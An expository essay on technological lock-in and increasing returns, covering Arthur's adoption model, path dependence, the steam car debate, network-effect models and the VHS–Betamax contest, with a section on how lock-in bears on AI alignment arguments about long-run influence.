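# Increasing returns and technological lock-in: can early technical choices narrow the options of later generations?

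## Increasing returns, lock-in and the choices of later generations

Some technologies become more attractive to new users as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns to adoption. When two such technologies can do the same job, an early lead may determine which one a society keeps, and the society may go on using it long after the reasons for that lead have gone. This is called technological lock-in. The economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David began its modern study in the 1980s, and researchers have long disagreed about what its few famous cases, above all the QWERTY keyboard, prove. The dispute now matters outside economic history because companies and governments are quickly building the physical basis of an AI economy that later generations will inherit.

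Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), introduced the problem with the example of an island where cars arrive at about the same time. Drivers can use either side of the road and have no built-in preference, so at first some drive on the left and others on the right. But the benefit of driving on either side rises with the share of drivers already using it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers adopt it too, until everyone drives on the same side.

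Arthur identifies four properties of such processes, and the island shows all of them. The outcome may be inefficient, because nothing in the process favours the better side, if there is one, even though every driver chose sensibly given what the others were doing. It is inflexible, because offering individual drivers a small payment to change sides would achieve nothing when few would accept it while everyone else stayed put, so policy has to use some other method. It is unpredictable, since someone who knew every driver's preferences could say in advance that one side would prevail but not which. It also depends on small events that never average out, so a dog running into the road or the placing of the first traffic lights can permanently decide which side prevails.

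Most of economics deals with the opposite situation, diminishing returns, where accidents of this kind average out. In Arthur's example, hydroelectric power, the best dam sites are used first, so each further dam costs more and produces less power, and other ways of generating electricity keep a share of the market whatever happened in the early years. A modest subsidy shifts those shares a little, whereas it has no effect on the island.

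Arthur did not think the island case was typical. He thought that, most commonly, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and by the time conditions change, users and their machinery have adapted to it so thoroughly that better alternatives cannot get established. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN, the narrow gauge of British railways and the American colour television system. Engineers had sound reasons for each at the time, but in his view each had carved "an inefficient groove that the future finds hard to escape". This version of the argument matters for later generations because it does not require anyone to make a mistake at the start. In 1983 it was still a conjecture, and Arthur wrote that whether his results applied to any part of the actual economy remained to be proven. According to Scott Page's commentary *Competing Technologies,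 Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the version Arthur published in 1989 has over 13,000 citations, which shows how much interest the conjecture aroused but not whether it is true.

### Path dependence and the installed base

Increasing returns to adoption means that a technology's payoff to the next adopter rises with the number of existing adopters. Path dependence is a wider idea. Douglas Puffert, in a survey for the Economic History Association's website, uses the term for cases where an economic result depends on earlier results and present conditions alone cannot explain it. For example, studying an island as it is today would not explain why people there drive on the left.

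David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, put this in terms of probability. If people move between town and country with fixed yearly odds in each direction, the population settles towards the same proportions whatever the initial split. Mathematicians call such a process, in which the starting point eventually stops mattering, ergodic. If there are instead two end states that nobody leaves, as on the island, where "everyone on the left" and "everyone on the right" both persist once reached, the outcome depends on the route the process took. David defines path-dependent processes negatively as those that cannot shake free of their history. He defines them positively as random processes whose asymptotic distribution (the long-run odds of the various outcomes) evolves as a function of the process's own history.

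David stressed that path dependence, under either definition, does not by itself make an outcome inefficient, and that an observer could predict the outcomes of some path-dependent processes. The inefficiency and unpredictability that Arthur described therefore have to be established case by case. A good account of the events is enough to show that history steered an outcome. It is considerably harder to show that the outcome is worse than it might have been, because one has to say how the alternative would have turned out with the same decades of use and investment, which nobody has observed.

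Much of the dispute over lock-in is about whether an inferior outcome can survive when someone could have foreseen it and had a profitable way to fix it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics, accept that history can matter but doubt that this happens often. By Puffert's account, they hold that no one has demonstrated a real example. In their terms, an error that nobody could have foreseen is not a market failure. That may be little comfort to people who live with the error a century later, so the question of later generations is partly separate from the one Liebowitz and Margolis set out to answer.

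Technological lock-in here means a state in which users keep a technology because switching would cost them more than they would gain, or because they cannot switch together. They are usually held by the installed base, the stock of equipment, skills and complementary goods already committed to the technology. Railway gauge shows how durable that stock can be. George Stephenson, the British engineer, had worked with rails four feet eight and a half inches apart on the coal tramways near Newcastle, and he used the same gauge on the first modern railways. Engineers have usually preferred a broader gauge, yet Stephenson's now accounts for over half of the world's railway routes. As Puffert points out, none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. The gauge has lasted because railways replace their equipment piece by piece, and each new piece has to fit the old ones.

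Four sources of increasing returns account for most of the well-known cases:

- Network effects make a product worth more to each user the more others use it or a compatible one, as a railway gains from sharing a gauge with its neighbours.
- Trained skill ties people to the equipment they learned on, so that employers buy the machines that workers know and workers learn the machines that employers buy.
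- Learning lowers a technology's cost or raises its quality as producers and users gain experience with it, which leaves a rival that never got the experience looking worse than it might have been.
- Long-lived infrastructure stays in service for decades and draws further investment designed to fit it.

Infrastructure belongs on the list only because of the last part of that sentence. Puffert calls durability alone the most trivial form of path dependence, because its effect ends when the equipment wears out.

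### Why the question arises for AI

One influential view of advanced AI depends on people being able to put off deciding what they want. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts from an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher. Suppose an unaligned AI, one that does not pursue what people intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at acquiring influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humanity keeps its 99%.

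The symmetry holds only if people can match whatever the AI does, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. In the simplest case, an aligned AI makes the same investments as the unaligned one, but the returns go to humans.

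Christiano thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways in which it could fail, beginning with the possibility that people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones. None of the eleven concerns a technical standard, a chip design or a power grid, because of a premise he states early on. He holds that long-run outcomes depend on how much influence each set of preferences has and on which outcomes are achievable at all. He argues that what people do now changes the influence (or causes extinction) but barely changes what is achievable, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars, and human decisions speed up or delay the settlement of space by only decades.

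Technological lock-in challenges that premise. If the AI build-out fixes technical paths that later people would reject on reflection but could not afford to leave, then some outcomes become unreachable while everyone is still gathering influence. Taylor's arithmetic would still hold, because the unaligned AI would face the same grid and chips as everybody else, and humans might well keep their 99%. But they could achieve less with it. Wei Dai, who pressed Christiano at length in the comments on the post, wrote that people slide between the claim that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence and the stronger claim that capturing it would lead to an acceptable outcome. Technological lock-in weakens the stronger claim and leaves the first mostly intact.

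Christiano does not discuss this case, but he could fairly reply that he is concerned with the very long run, and it is hard to believe that a chip design from the 2020s would still constrain a civilisation spread over many star systems. This reply looks weaker over a generation or two. He thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years of his writing, and if people mean to take stock of their values at around that time, they will do so while living with technology the present generation built. How much that technology would constrain them is an empirical question, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect that it would not constrain them at all.

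### Locked-in technologies and locked-in values

Writers on the long-term future also use the word "lock-in", usually in a different sense. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and the set of possible outcomes was much smaller afterwards. (They take AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) Their chief concern is global value lock-in, in which the many different values that powerful actors might have come to hold narrow to a much smaller set, and it becomes very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it.

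The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot escape, perhaps because no good way out exists. In many of the cases that worry him, the people in power could change their views and remake their society, but they won't. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have occurred, that can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be.

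MacAskill's complaint illustrates the difference between technological lock-in and value lock-in. People may want to abandon a locked-in technology but find switching too expensive, whereas people with locked-in values don't want to change them even if they could. Either can occur without the other. For example, a society could keep using a bad keyboard while its views on justice change every decade. Technological lock-in also usually lasts for far less time than MacAskill has in mind. Stephenson's gauge has lasted about two centuries, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider millions of years. Technology enters the argument about values mainly as a tool, for instance in the form of AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely. Whether such tools would make lock-in permanent is a separate dispute.

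Finnveden and colleagues considered another definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, on which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". They rejected it because it requires specifying who has which options, and this is hard to do for, say, beings whose makers designed them to dislike certain changes. They admitted that their own definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

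For technologies, though, lock-in is better defined by what it would cost people to switch if they changed their minds. We can usually say who could switch and roughly what they would have to pay. A definition based on uncertainty alone would also fail to distinguish a standard that people keep because, after much thought, they still like it from one that they keep because they are stuck.

### Narrowing as a matter of cost

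MacAskill says that no sharp line separates lock-in from other path dependence, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty counts as "notable". The same is true for technologies, but there one can at least measure the gain from switching against its cost. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a short online notebook entry, gives the usual rule that users stay with the old technology unless the discounted present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. If switching would save a firm 100 dollars a year for ever, the saving is worth 100/0.05, or 2,000 dollars, today at a discount rate of 5%. The firm switches if the cost is 1,500 dollars. If the cost is 2,500 dollars, it stays and could fairly be called locked in, but a subsidy of a little over 500 dollars would make switching worthwhile.

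Increasing returns make it harder to judge whether switching technologies is worthwhile, because the saving may appear only if other firms switch too. Each firm may then be right to stay as long as the rest do, even where all of them would gain by moving together. In Arthur's account, a locked-in market is inflexible in the sense that a small subsidy to the excluded technology fails to re-establish it. A large subsidy can still swing the whole market and drive out the dominant technology, but the subsidy required grows with each new adopter.

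A technical choice narrows the options of later generations, and the natural measure of how much is its reversal cost, which is the cost of converting the installed base, coordinating the switch, and bringing the neglected alternative up to standard. A choice with a low reversal cost hardly binds anyone, even if the technology is used everywhere. The measure also has to account for who pays, because a reversal that would ruin one generation financially might be a modest public project for a richer one, provided that the installed base had not grown as fast as wealth.

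## How chance can select a technology: Arthur's adoption model

The cost of reversing a technical choice matters only if a society can end up with a technology it would rather not have. Economists had long suspected that increasing returns could cause this, but they could not work out how. The English economist Alfred Marshall reasoned in 1890 that if several firms all enjoyed increasing returns, the market would go to whichever "first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. In *Increasing Returns*, a short account of his own work, Arthur writes that he saw a way around this problem in the 1980s, which was to follow the market as it built up, one adoption at a time, and let small random events push it one way or the other. Four leading journals rejected the resulting paper over six years.

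### Two technologies and two kinds of buyer

In Arthur's model of 1983, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers keep their old equipment until it wears out. They need working machinery, so they then choose whichever of A and B gives them the higher return and stay with it. Each purchase makes the technology slightly better for the next buyer, because its makers learn from experience and build what they learn into later versions, but machines already sold do not improve.

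There are two types of buyer, R and S, in equal numbers. R-types naturally prefer A and S-types naturally prefer B. Each buyer's payoff is a starting value plus a fixed amount for every past adoption of the technology, where n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of past adopters:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a(R) + r·n(A) | b(R) + r·n(B) |
| S-type | a(S) + s·n(A) | b(S) + s·n(B) |

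Returns are increasing if r and s are positive, constant if they are zero and diminishing if they are negative.

Let a(R) = 10, b(R) = 8, a(S) = 8, b(S) = 11 and r = s = 0.1. The first R-type to arrive gets 10 from A and 8 from B, so it chooses A. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff, so R-types switch to B only when B leads by more than 20 adopters, which makes up the difference of 2. S-types prefer B by 3, so they switch to A only when A leads by more than 30. In general, if d = n(A) − n(B) is A's lead, R-types switch to B when d falls below −(a(R) − b(R))/r, and S-types switch to A when d rises above (b(S) − a(S))/s.

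Arthur imagines an observer who knows every payoff and is uncertain only about the order in which people's old machines wear out, so each new arrival looks equally likely to be an R or an S. He calls the events that determine this order "historical small events". They need not be truly random, as long as they are too small for the observer's description of the economy to include them.

### The lead as a random walk

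While d lies between −20 and +30, every R-type takes A and every S-type takes B. The lead therefore moves up or down by one with equal probability, which makes it a random walk. Once d passes +30, the S-types take A as well, so A's lead can only grow and B gains no more adopters. Once d falls below −20, the R-types take B as well, and B's lead can only grow. These limits are absorbing barriers, since a walk that crosses one never comes back.

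With diminishing returns, the barriers reflect the walk instead of absorbing it. If r and s are −0.1, R-types switch to B once A is 20 ahead, and S-types switch to A once B is 30 ahead. Past either point everybody picks the technology that is behind, so A's lead stays between about −30 and +20. After 10,000 adoptions, A's market share must be within about 0.15 percentage points of 50%. With constant returns there are no barriers, but the lead grows so slowly compared with the market (typically to about 100 after 10,000 adoptions) that the shares still settle at 50% each.

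Under increasing returns, A's lead is as likely to rise as to fall with each adoption, so its average over all possible histories stays at zero. When the contest ends, the lead is +30 with probability p, meaning A has won, and −20 otherwise. So 30p − 20(1 − p) = 0, which gives A a chance of winning of p = 0.4. This is the starting distance to B's barrier divided by the distance between the two barriers. The average squared lead, d², rises by one with each adoption until the contest ends, when it is 0.4 × 900 + 0.6 × 400 = 600, so the contest lasts 600 adoptions on average.

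These figures treat a buyer who is indifferent as having already switched. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that derives the barriers in detail, requires the lead to go strictly past the switching point. That puts the barriers at −21 and +31, A's chance at 0.404 and the average length at 651. (Its formula for evenly matched buyers gives B's chance under A's name, as one can check by starting the walk at A's barrier.)

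B is the better technology for these buyers as a group. If everyone used the same technology, the average starting payoff would be 9.5 with B and 9 with A. The market still settles on A two times in five.

How long 600 adoptions take depends on the pace of adoption. If utilities order thirty power plants a year, they take twenty years. If a thousand people install an app every hour, they take 36 minutes. Faster adoption therefore shortens the time anyone has to intervene, but it doesn't change each technology's odds of winning. Stronger increasing returns don't change the odds either, provided r and s rise in the same proportion. Doubling both halves the distance to each barrier and cuts the average number of adoptions before lock-in to 150.

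Chance has this much influence only because the two types are equally common. If 55% of arrivals are R-types, A wins about 98% of the time, according to the appendix's formula for unequal numbers, so someone who knew the proportions could almost always predict the winner. Yet B would still be better on average, by 9.35 to 9.1, because the S-types have a stronger preference than the R-types. Evidence that a technology's victory was predictable therefore does not show that it was the right one.

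### Sensible choices and a worse result

An inferior technology can win even when all the buyers are alike and nothing is random. Arthur's 1989 article gives an example, which Liebowitz and Margolis examine at length in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first buyer gets 10 from A or 4 from B. Each adoption of A raises A's payoff by 0.1, and each adoption of B raises B's by 0.3, so the payoffs would be equal if each technology had thirty adopters. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever has a reason to try B. After a hundred purchases, the next buyer gets 20 from A. That buyer would have got 34 from B if the first hundred had chosen it, but since none did, B's payoff is still 4.

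The first hundred buyers receive a total of 1,495 from A and would have received 1,885 from B. If they had all chosen B, the first thirty would have lost 93 between them compared with choosing A, and the later ones would have gained 483. B is better for the group as a whole once there are more than 61 buyers. (Liebowitz and Margolis put the figure at fifty, but the payoffs do not add up to that.) The early buyers have no reason to accept this loss, because the people who would benefit have not arrived yet and cannot pay them. Arthur attributed the problem to this missing market between early and late adopters.

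Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that the market would stay missing. If payoffs rise with the number of earlier buyers, they argue, everyone would rather go last, so something must already be persuading people to go first. In Arthur's model, buyers can't wait because their old machines have worn out. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that ownership could provide the incentive. In their example, A and B are two towns where firms gain from having other firms nearby. Someone who owned the land in town B could pay the first firms to move there and recover the money from later tenants. Town B eventually creates more wealth, so its owner could afford to outbid the owner of town A. Patent owners could do the same for technologies.

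This argument is a good one where a technology has a wealthy owner with good foresight. Arthur's model deliberately excludes such owners, though he considered creating them by giving early adopters limited rights to compensation from later users. He thought this would only partly work. If the rights covered one narrow design, latecomers would avoid them by using a slightly different design. If they covered a whole field, such as steam propulsion, they would stop other people from exploring it.

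Buyers' foresight is a weaker safeguard against lock-in than it seems. If payoffs depend on the eventual number of adopters, fully informed buyers might all choose B, as Liebowitz and Margolis argue they will, but choosing A is equally rational if each buyer expects the others to choose A. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse.

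### Subsidies before and after lock-in

The model also shows why the timing of a subsidy matters. In the example with two types, if a government pays 1 unit from the start to everyone who chooses B, the R-types' preference for A shrinks from 2 to 1 and the S-types' preference for B grows from 3 to 4. The barriers move to −10 and +40, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If the government waits until A is 31 ahead, just past the old barrier, the subsidy makes it possible for B to win again, but A still wins with probability 0.82. After ten more adoptions, A's lead is past the new barrier too, and the subsidy no longer changes anyone's choice.

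Suppose that A is 1,030 ahead. An S-type will choose B only for a subsidy of more than 100, and an R-type only for more than 105. Below 100, nobody takes the subsidy. Above 105, everybody chooses B and A's lead shrinks with every purchase. If the subsidy lasts long enough, B captures the market and keeps it after the payments stop. Both technologies sell only if the subsidy is between 100 and 105. But a fixed subsidy of 102 only starts a new random walk in A's lead, with barriers at +1,000 and +1,050. Arthur concluded that if road and rail both have increasing returns, a government that tries to keep a healthy balance between them by supporting whichever has fallen behind would be on a "razor-edge".

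Fully reversing the lead would cost the government about 55,000 units over some 1,050 purchases if it cut the subsidy by 0.1 after each purchase, so that the subsidy was always just big enough. Reversing half the lead would cost about a quarter as much, because the subsidy would be smaller and needed for fewer purchases.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, found much the same in computer simulations with 20,000 adopters. Changing the strength of the network effects, even by orders of magnitude, usually left the locked-in technology in place. This is because, with A 1,030 ahead, s would have to fall from 0.1 to below 0.003 before S-types went back to B. When they forced a break-out by changing the values still further, the market generally switched completely to the other technology. It sometimes returned to a balance, but only when the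 market was large enough. They argue that breaking out normally takes a third influence besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions.

A government with a clear favourite should therefore support it at the outset, as Arthur advised, but that is also when the government knows least. Arthur cited the controversy over solar energy subsidies as an example of how hard it can be to tell what a technology will eventually return. He also noted that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs.

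### How both technologies can survive

The result that one technology must take the whole market depends on payoffs rising without limit. If each technology instead stops improving after its first fifteen adopters, experience can never add more than 1.5 to its payoff. R-types prefer A by 2, so no amount of success for B will win them over, and the two technologies share the market. Arthur accepted that the market could be shared when returns level off. But if improvement stopped only after a thousand adoptions of each technology, one would nearly always lock the other out before then, and the loser would never get the experience it needed to catch up.

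Strong differences between users, like weak returns, allow competing technologies to share a market. Arthur's historical example is cotton spinning, where two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked only with a narrow range of cotton grades. Manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton, so some always had a reason to keep the mule.

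Returns can also keep rising, but more and more slowly. Suppose that each technology starts with one user and that every doubling of its adopters adds 1 to its payoff. R-types then choose B only when it has more than four times as many adopters as A, and S-types choose A only when it has more than eight times as many as B. Luck can easily produce such ratios early on, but they are practically impossible among several hundred buyers arriving at random. A run of four S-types at the start, for example, is enough to lock in B. If neither technology takes a large enough lead early, the market splits evenly, so the process can end in three ways instead of two.

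In this version, what matters is each technology's share of the market. Mathematicians study processes of this kind with an imaginary urn. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), a review of the subject, describes an urn to which someone keeps adding black or white balls. The chance that the next ball is black depends on the fraction of black balls already in the urn. Three groups discovered the model independently, two in 1980 and the third, Arthur with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, in 1983. *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) continued the work.

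The central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the proportion of black balls eventually settles at a value where the chance of adding another black ball equals that proportion. In the doubling example, those values are 0, one half and 1. The proportion can settle only at a value that is also stable. Suppose A's chance of winning the next buyer is 50% when it has half the market but 55% when it has 51%. A small lead then tends to grow, so the market cannot stay at an even split. If the chance at 51% were only 50.5%, A's share would drift back towards half, even though its popularity still helped it a little.

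So one technology takes over only if increasing returns are strong enough, near the point where the market would otherwise settle, to push the market away from that point. Arthur applied the urn results to the case in which every buyer has different preferences, so there are no sharp barriers and adoption shifts gradually toward the leader. He thought that whether one technology excluded the other then depended crucially on how far buyers' preferences were correlated.

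Arthur also assumed an unlimited supply of buyers, which guarantees that the walk eventually reaches a barrier. Real markets are finite. In the worked example, about four out of five markets with 200 buyers would run out of customers before either technology was locked in, as would more than a third of those with 600 buyers. Lock-in takes 600 adoptions on average, but a few very long contests raise that average, and half of all contests are over by about 450.

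Owners of competing technologies can change which one wins by setting prices. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994) added strategic pricing to the urn approach in *Generalized urn schemes and technological dynamics*. Markets still seem to tip even with such pricing, because Farrell and Klemperer conclude in their survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that competition between incompatible networks is at first sensitive to sellers' offers and random events and later tips to monopoly.

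### The steam car

Arthur suspected that steam might have made a better car engine than petrol if engineers had developed it properly. In the 1890s, steam, electricity and petrol competed to power cars. By his account, petrol gained its decisive advantage in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam designs. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol and built petrol cars in quantity. Arthur warned against trusting engineering claims too far, but he noted that the steam cycle is in principle more thermodynamically efficient. He also cited a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that engineers could design a steam system that weighed about the same as a conventional one, with fuel costs no higher and perhaps lower.

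If that study was right, the engine it describes was roughly as good as the petrol engine people already had, so drivers lost little by being locked in to petrol.

The economic historian James Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-In' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, disputes that there was any lock-in. In 1900, American makers produced 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 cars with internal combustion engines. Steam was therefore ahead two years after petrol had supposedly won, and its cars were the cheapest, at an average of 682 dollars. The number of firms entering the American industry with steam cars rose from 8 in 1898 to 34 in 1901. If increasing returns had been strong, steam should have pulled away. Instead, only 6 firms entered with steam cars in 1904, and all but 300 of the 21,692 cars made in the United States that year had internal combustion engines. This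 was four years before Ford began making the Model T in large batches, so economies of mass production cannot have decided the outcome. The best-selling steam car, the Locomobile, failed even though it had been made in larger numbers than any petrol car of its time.

American manufacturers had largely abandoned steam ten years before the 1914 outbreak of hoof-and-mouth disease. These dates therefore contradict a popular story that the outbreak ended the use of steam by closing the public horse troughs where drivers filled their boilers.

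Foreman-Peck himself attributes the steam car's defeat to its fuel consumption. The successful steamers burned petrol to heat water, and in an American trial in 1902 they averaged 8.4 miles per gallon, against 16.1 for cars with internal combustion engines. Steam cars were simpler and cheaper to build, so they suited people who did not drive far, especially in the United States, where petrol cost perhaps half as much as in Europe. As cars became more reliable and people drove them further, running costs came to outweigh the purchase price. The internal combustion engine was also improving quickly. Average speeds in the French road races, which it dominated, rose from 11.8 miles per hour in 1895 to 30.8 in 1900, although the courses differed.

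Foreman-Peck also argues from repetition. Steam lost in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. If it had had an even chance in each country, and the four contests had been independent, it would have lost all of them only about 6% of the time. But the contests were not independent, which weakens the argument. He himself describes American firms copying European cars, and Henry Ford's engineers working out what a part from a crashed French car was made of. The calculation also doesn't rule out a smaller chance for steam. With a one-in-four chance in each country, it would have lost all four contests about a third of the time.

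Foreman-Peck's evidence on dates and fuel is much stronger, and it seriously weakens the claim that a small early lead decided the contest. It does not settle how good steam cars could have become, because the 1902 trial tested early designs and Arthur's argument was about how they might have developed. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, part of the US central bank, most economists would agree with Foreman-Peck that the market picked the best engine. He does leave some room for history, writing that the mix of engines differed between countries for two or three decades before the basic conditions of the world economy reasserted themselves.

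## Network effects, and the contest between VHS and Betamax

Buyers in Arthur's basic model respond only to past adoptions. But much of the value of a telephone or video recorder depends on how many people will own a compatible one, which buyers can only guess. So the winner may depend on what buyers expect others to buy as well as on the order in which they arrive.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of these network effects. A telephone is more useful when more people have one. A computer is more useful when many people own the same kind, because software companies write more programs for machines that sell well. Foreign cars sold slowly at first because buyers knew that fewer garages could service them. The size of a network depends on which products work together, so two brands of computer that run the same software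 belong to one network.

### Critical mass

Suppose 100 people are considering buying a device that costs 70. Each person values it at their own benefit, which is spread evenly between 0 and 50 across the group, plus 1 for every user.

If everybody expects 30 users, the device is worth buying only for the 20 people whose own benefit is at least 40. If everybody then expects 20 users, nobody buys. But if everybody starts by expecting 50 users, 60 people buy. Expecting 60 brings in 80 buyers, and expecting 80 brings in all 100. The critical mass, the number of users a product needs before it can attract the rest without help, is 40 here. So at the same price, either all 100 people or none of them may buy the device, depending on how many users they expect, and their expectation can prove correct in both cases.

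The critical mass in this example is twice the price minus 100. It falls to 20 at a price of 60 and disappears below 50, because at those prices the keenest people will buy even if they expect to be the only users.

Katz and Shapiro applied this idea to competing firms. In their model a customer will pay up to r + v(y), where r is the customer's own benefit and y is the network size that customers expect. The function v rises with y but gradually levels off. Customers form their expectations first, and then the firms decide how much to sell. In equilibrium, the expectations turn out to be correct.

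For example, take two firms with incompatible products and no production costs. Let r be spread evenly below a maximum of 10, with one customer per unit of r, and let v(y) = 40y/(y + 15). The price a firm can charge is then 10, plus v of its expected network, minus the total sales of both firms. If customers expect firm 1 to sell 15 units and firm 2 to sell none, firm 1 maximises its profit by selling 15 units at a price of 15. Firm 2 would have to pay people 5 to take its first unit, so it sells nothing. If customers expect the reverse, firm 2 sells 15 units and firm 1 sells none. If customers expect two equal networks, each firm sells about 8 units at a price of about 8. Costs and tastes are the same in all three outcomes.

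When the two products are compatible, only one equilibrium remains, in which each firm sells about 11.4 units at a price of about 11.4. The total gain to firms and customers is then about 517, compared with 337.5 when firm 1 has the market to itself. Firm 1 would still refuse compatibility, because its profit would fall from 225 to 129. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would make people better off overall, and that firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

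### Switching too late and switching too early

People who already own equipment also have to decide whether to switch to something better. Suppose firms A and B exchange files using an old standard, and a better one appears. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B stays | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | 5, 5 | 3, 2 |
| A switches | 2, 3 | 8, 8 |

Both firms would be better off if they switched together, but neither gains by switching alone, so staying put is also an equilibrium. If the firms move one after the other and know each other's payoffs, A switches and B follows, because B gets 8 by switching and only 3 by staying.

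A may not move if it is unsure what B wants. Suppose some firms are reluctant and would never follow. If A moves first, it gets 8 when B is keen and 2 when B is reluctant, compared with 5 for staying, so it will move only if it thinks B is more likely than not to be keen. If both firms are keen but each puts the other's chance of being keen at 40%, the expected payoff from moving is 4.4, less than the 5 from staying, and neither moves. Economists call this excess inertia, meaning that users stay with an old standard although all of them would be better off if they moved together.

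The two firms could solve this problem with a phone call, because neither has a reason to hide what it wants. The problem is much harder to solve when it involves millions of households, or when some users prefer the old standard and can gain by exaggerating how firmly they will stick to it.

The opposite mistake is called excess momentum. Suppose one person already owns old equipment and a second person is buying for the first time. If the newcomer buys the old type, each gets 6. If the newcomer buys the new type, the newcomer gets 7, while the owner gets 2, or 3 after paying to replace the old equipment. The newcomer therefore buys the new type and gains 1, while the owner loses at least 3.

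Both mistakes happen because people choosing a standard ignore the interests of others. When a changeover is gradual, the first people to adopt the new standard spend years in a small network, and later adopters get most of the benefit. Potential early adopters may therefore stay with the old standard too long, like the early buyers in Arthur's example with identical buyers. When they do switch, they have no reason to consider the losses of those who remain on the old standard.

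### When somebody owns the standard

The owner of a standard can sometimes subsidize the first users, as the landowner in Liebowitz and Margolis's example could pay the first firms to move to town B. Suppose the device in the first example costs 60 to make. If anyone may make it, competition holds the price at 60, and the product may never reach its critical mass of 20. The design's owner could sell it for 45. Ten people would buy it even if they expected no other users, and twenty more would then find it worth having. The owner would lose 15 on each of these thirty sales, or 450 in total. With thirty users, the device would keep spreading at a price of 64, and the owner could raise the price as the network grew, since even the least keen person would pay 100 to join a network of everyone. An average price of 67 for the other seventy buyers would more than recover the loss.

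Liebowitz and Margolis add that some supposed network externalities need no such remedy, because they only move money between buyers and sellers, with no loss to society. Ownership works well for the device above. But the owner of an established standard can also cut prices temporarily while a better rival is struggling to win its first users, and so keep the rival below its critical mass for good. Ownership therefore makes it more likely that somebody will pay to start a network, but not that the best network will win.

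### How VHS overtook Betamax

The best-known network contest was between Betamax and VHS, two home video recorder formats with incompatible cassettes. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, reconstructed it from interviews, company product lists and the trade press. Both designs descended from the U-Matic, a recorder that Sony had developed by 1971 and sold mainly to schools and other institutions. Sony, Matsushita and JVC (a smaller company that Matsushita controlled) had agreed in 1970 to share their video patents, which may explain why their home recorders were so similar in cost and performance.

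Sony was well ahead when it proposed in September 1974 that Matsushita and JVC adopt the Betamax as a common format, but it had already begun preparing its factory, which made design changes expensive. It also showed the machine to RCA, a leading American television company. RCA had tested 200 recorders of its own with American customers that year and concluded that a home recorder had to run for at least two hours. It turned down the Betamax, which ran for one.

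Sony launched the Betamax in Japan in the spring of 1975. When Hitachi asked for a licence that July, Sony refused, saying the machine was not yet perfected. Sony was still mainly interested in winning over Matsushita, and it was unwilling to build machines for other companies to sell under their own names, which Hitachi would have needed. Hitachi chose VHS that December.

Unlike Sony, JVC recruited partners before its design was finished, let them help improve it, and built machines for those that could not yet make their own. In the summer of 1976, Japan's trade ministry suggested that JVC adopt Betamax, but the companies could not agree. JVC launched VHS in Japan that October with two hours of playing time. Sony had a two-hour machine five months later, but it was not compatible with the one-hour Betamax.

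In February 1977 RCA asked Matsushita, which had just adopted VHS, for a recorder that could tape a whole football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled the playing time to four hours within about two months. By the end of March it had a contract to supply RCA with roughly 50,000 machines that year. Four other American brands, including General Electric and Magnavox, then joined the VHS group because they expected that whichever format RCA supported would probably dominate the American market. As in Katz and Shapiro's model, they based their decisions on a forecast, and those decisions helped VHS become the dominant format.

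The production figures that Cusumano and colleagues collected show what happened next.

| Year | Beta machines (thousands) | VHS machines (thousands) | Beta share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% |
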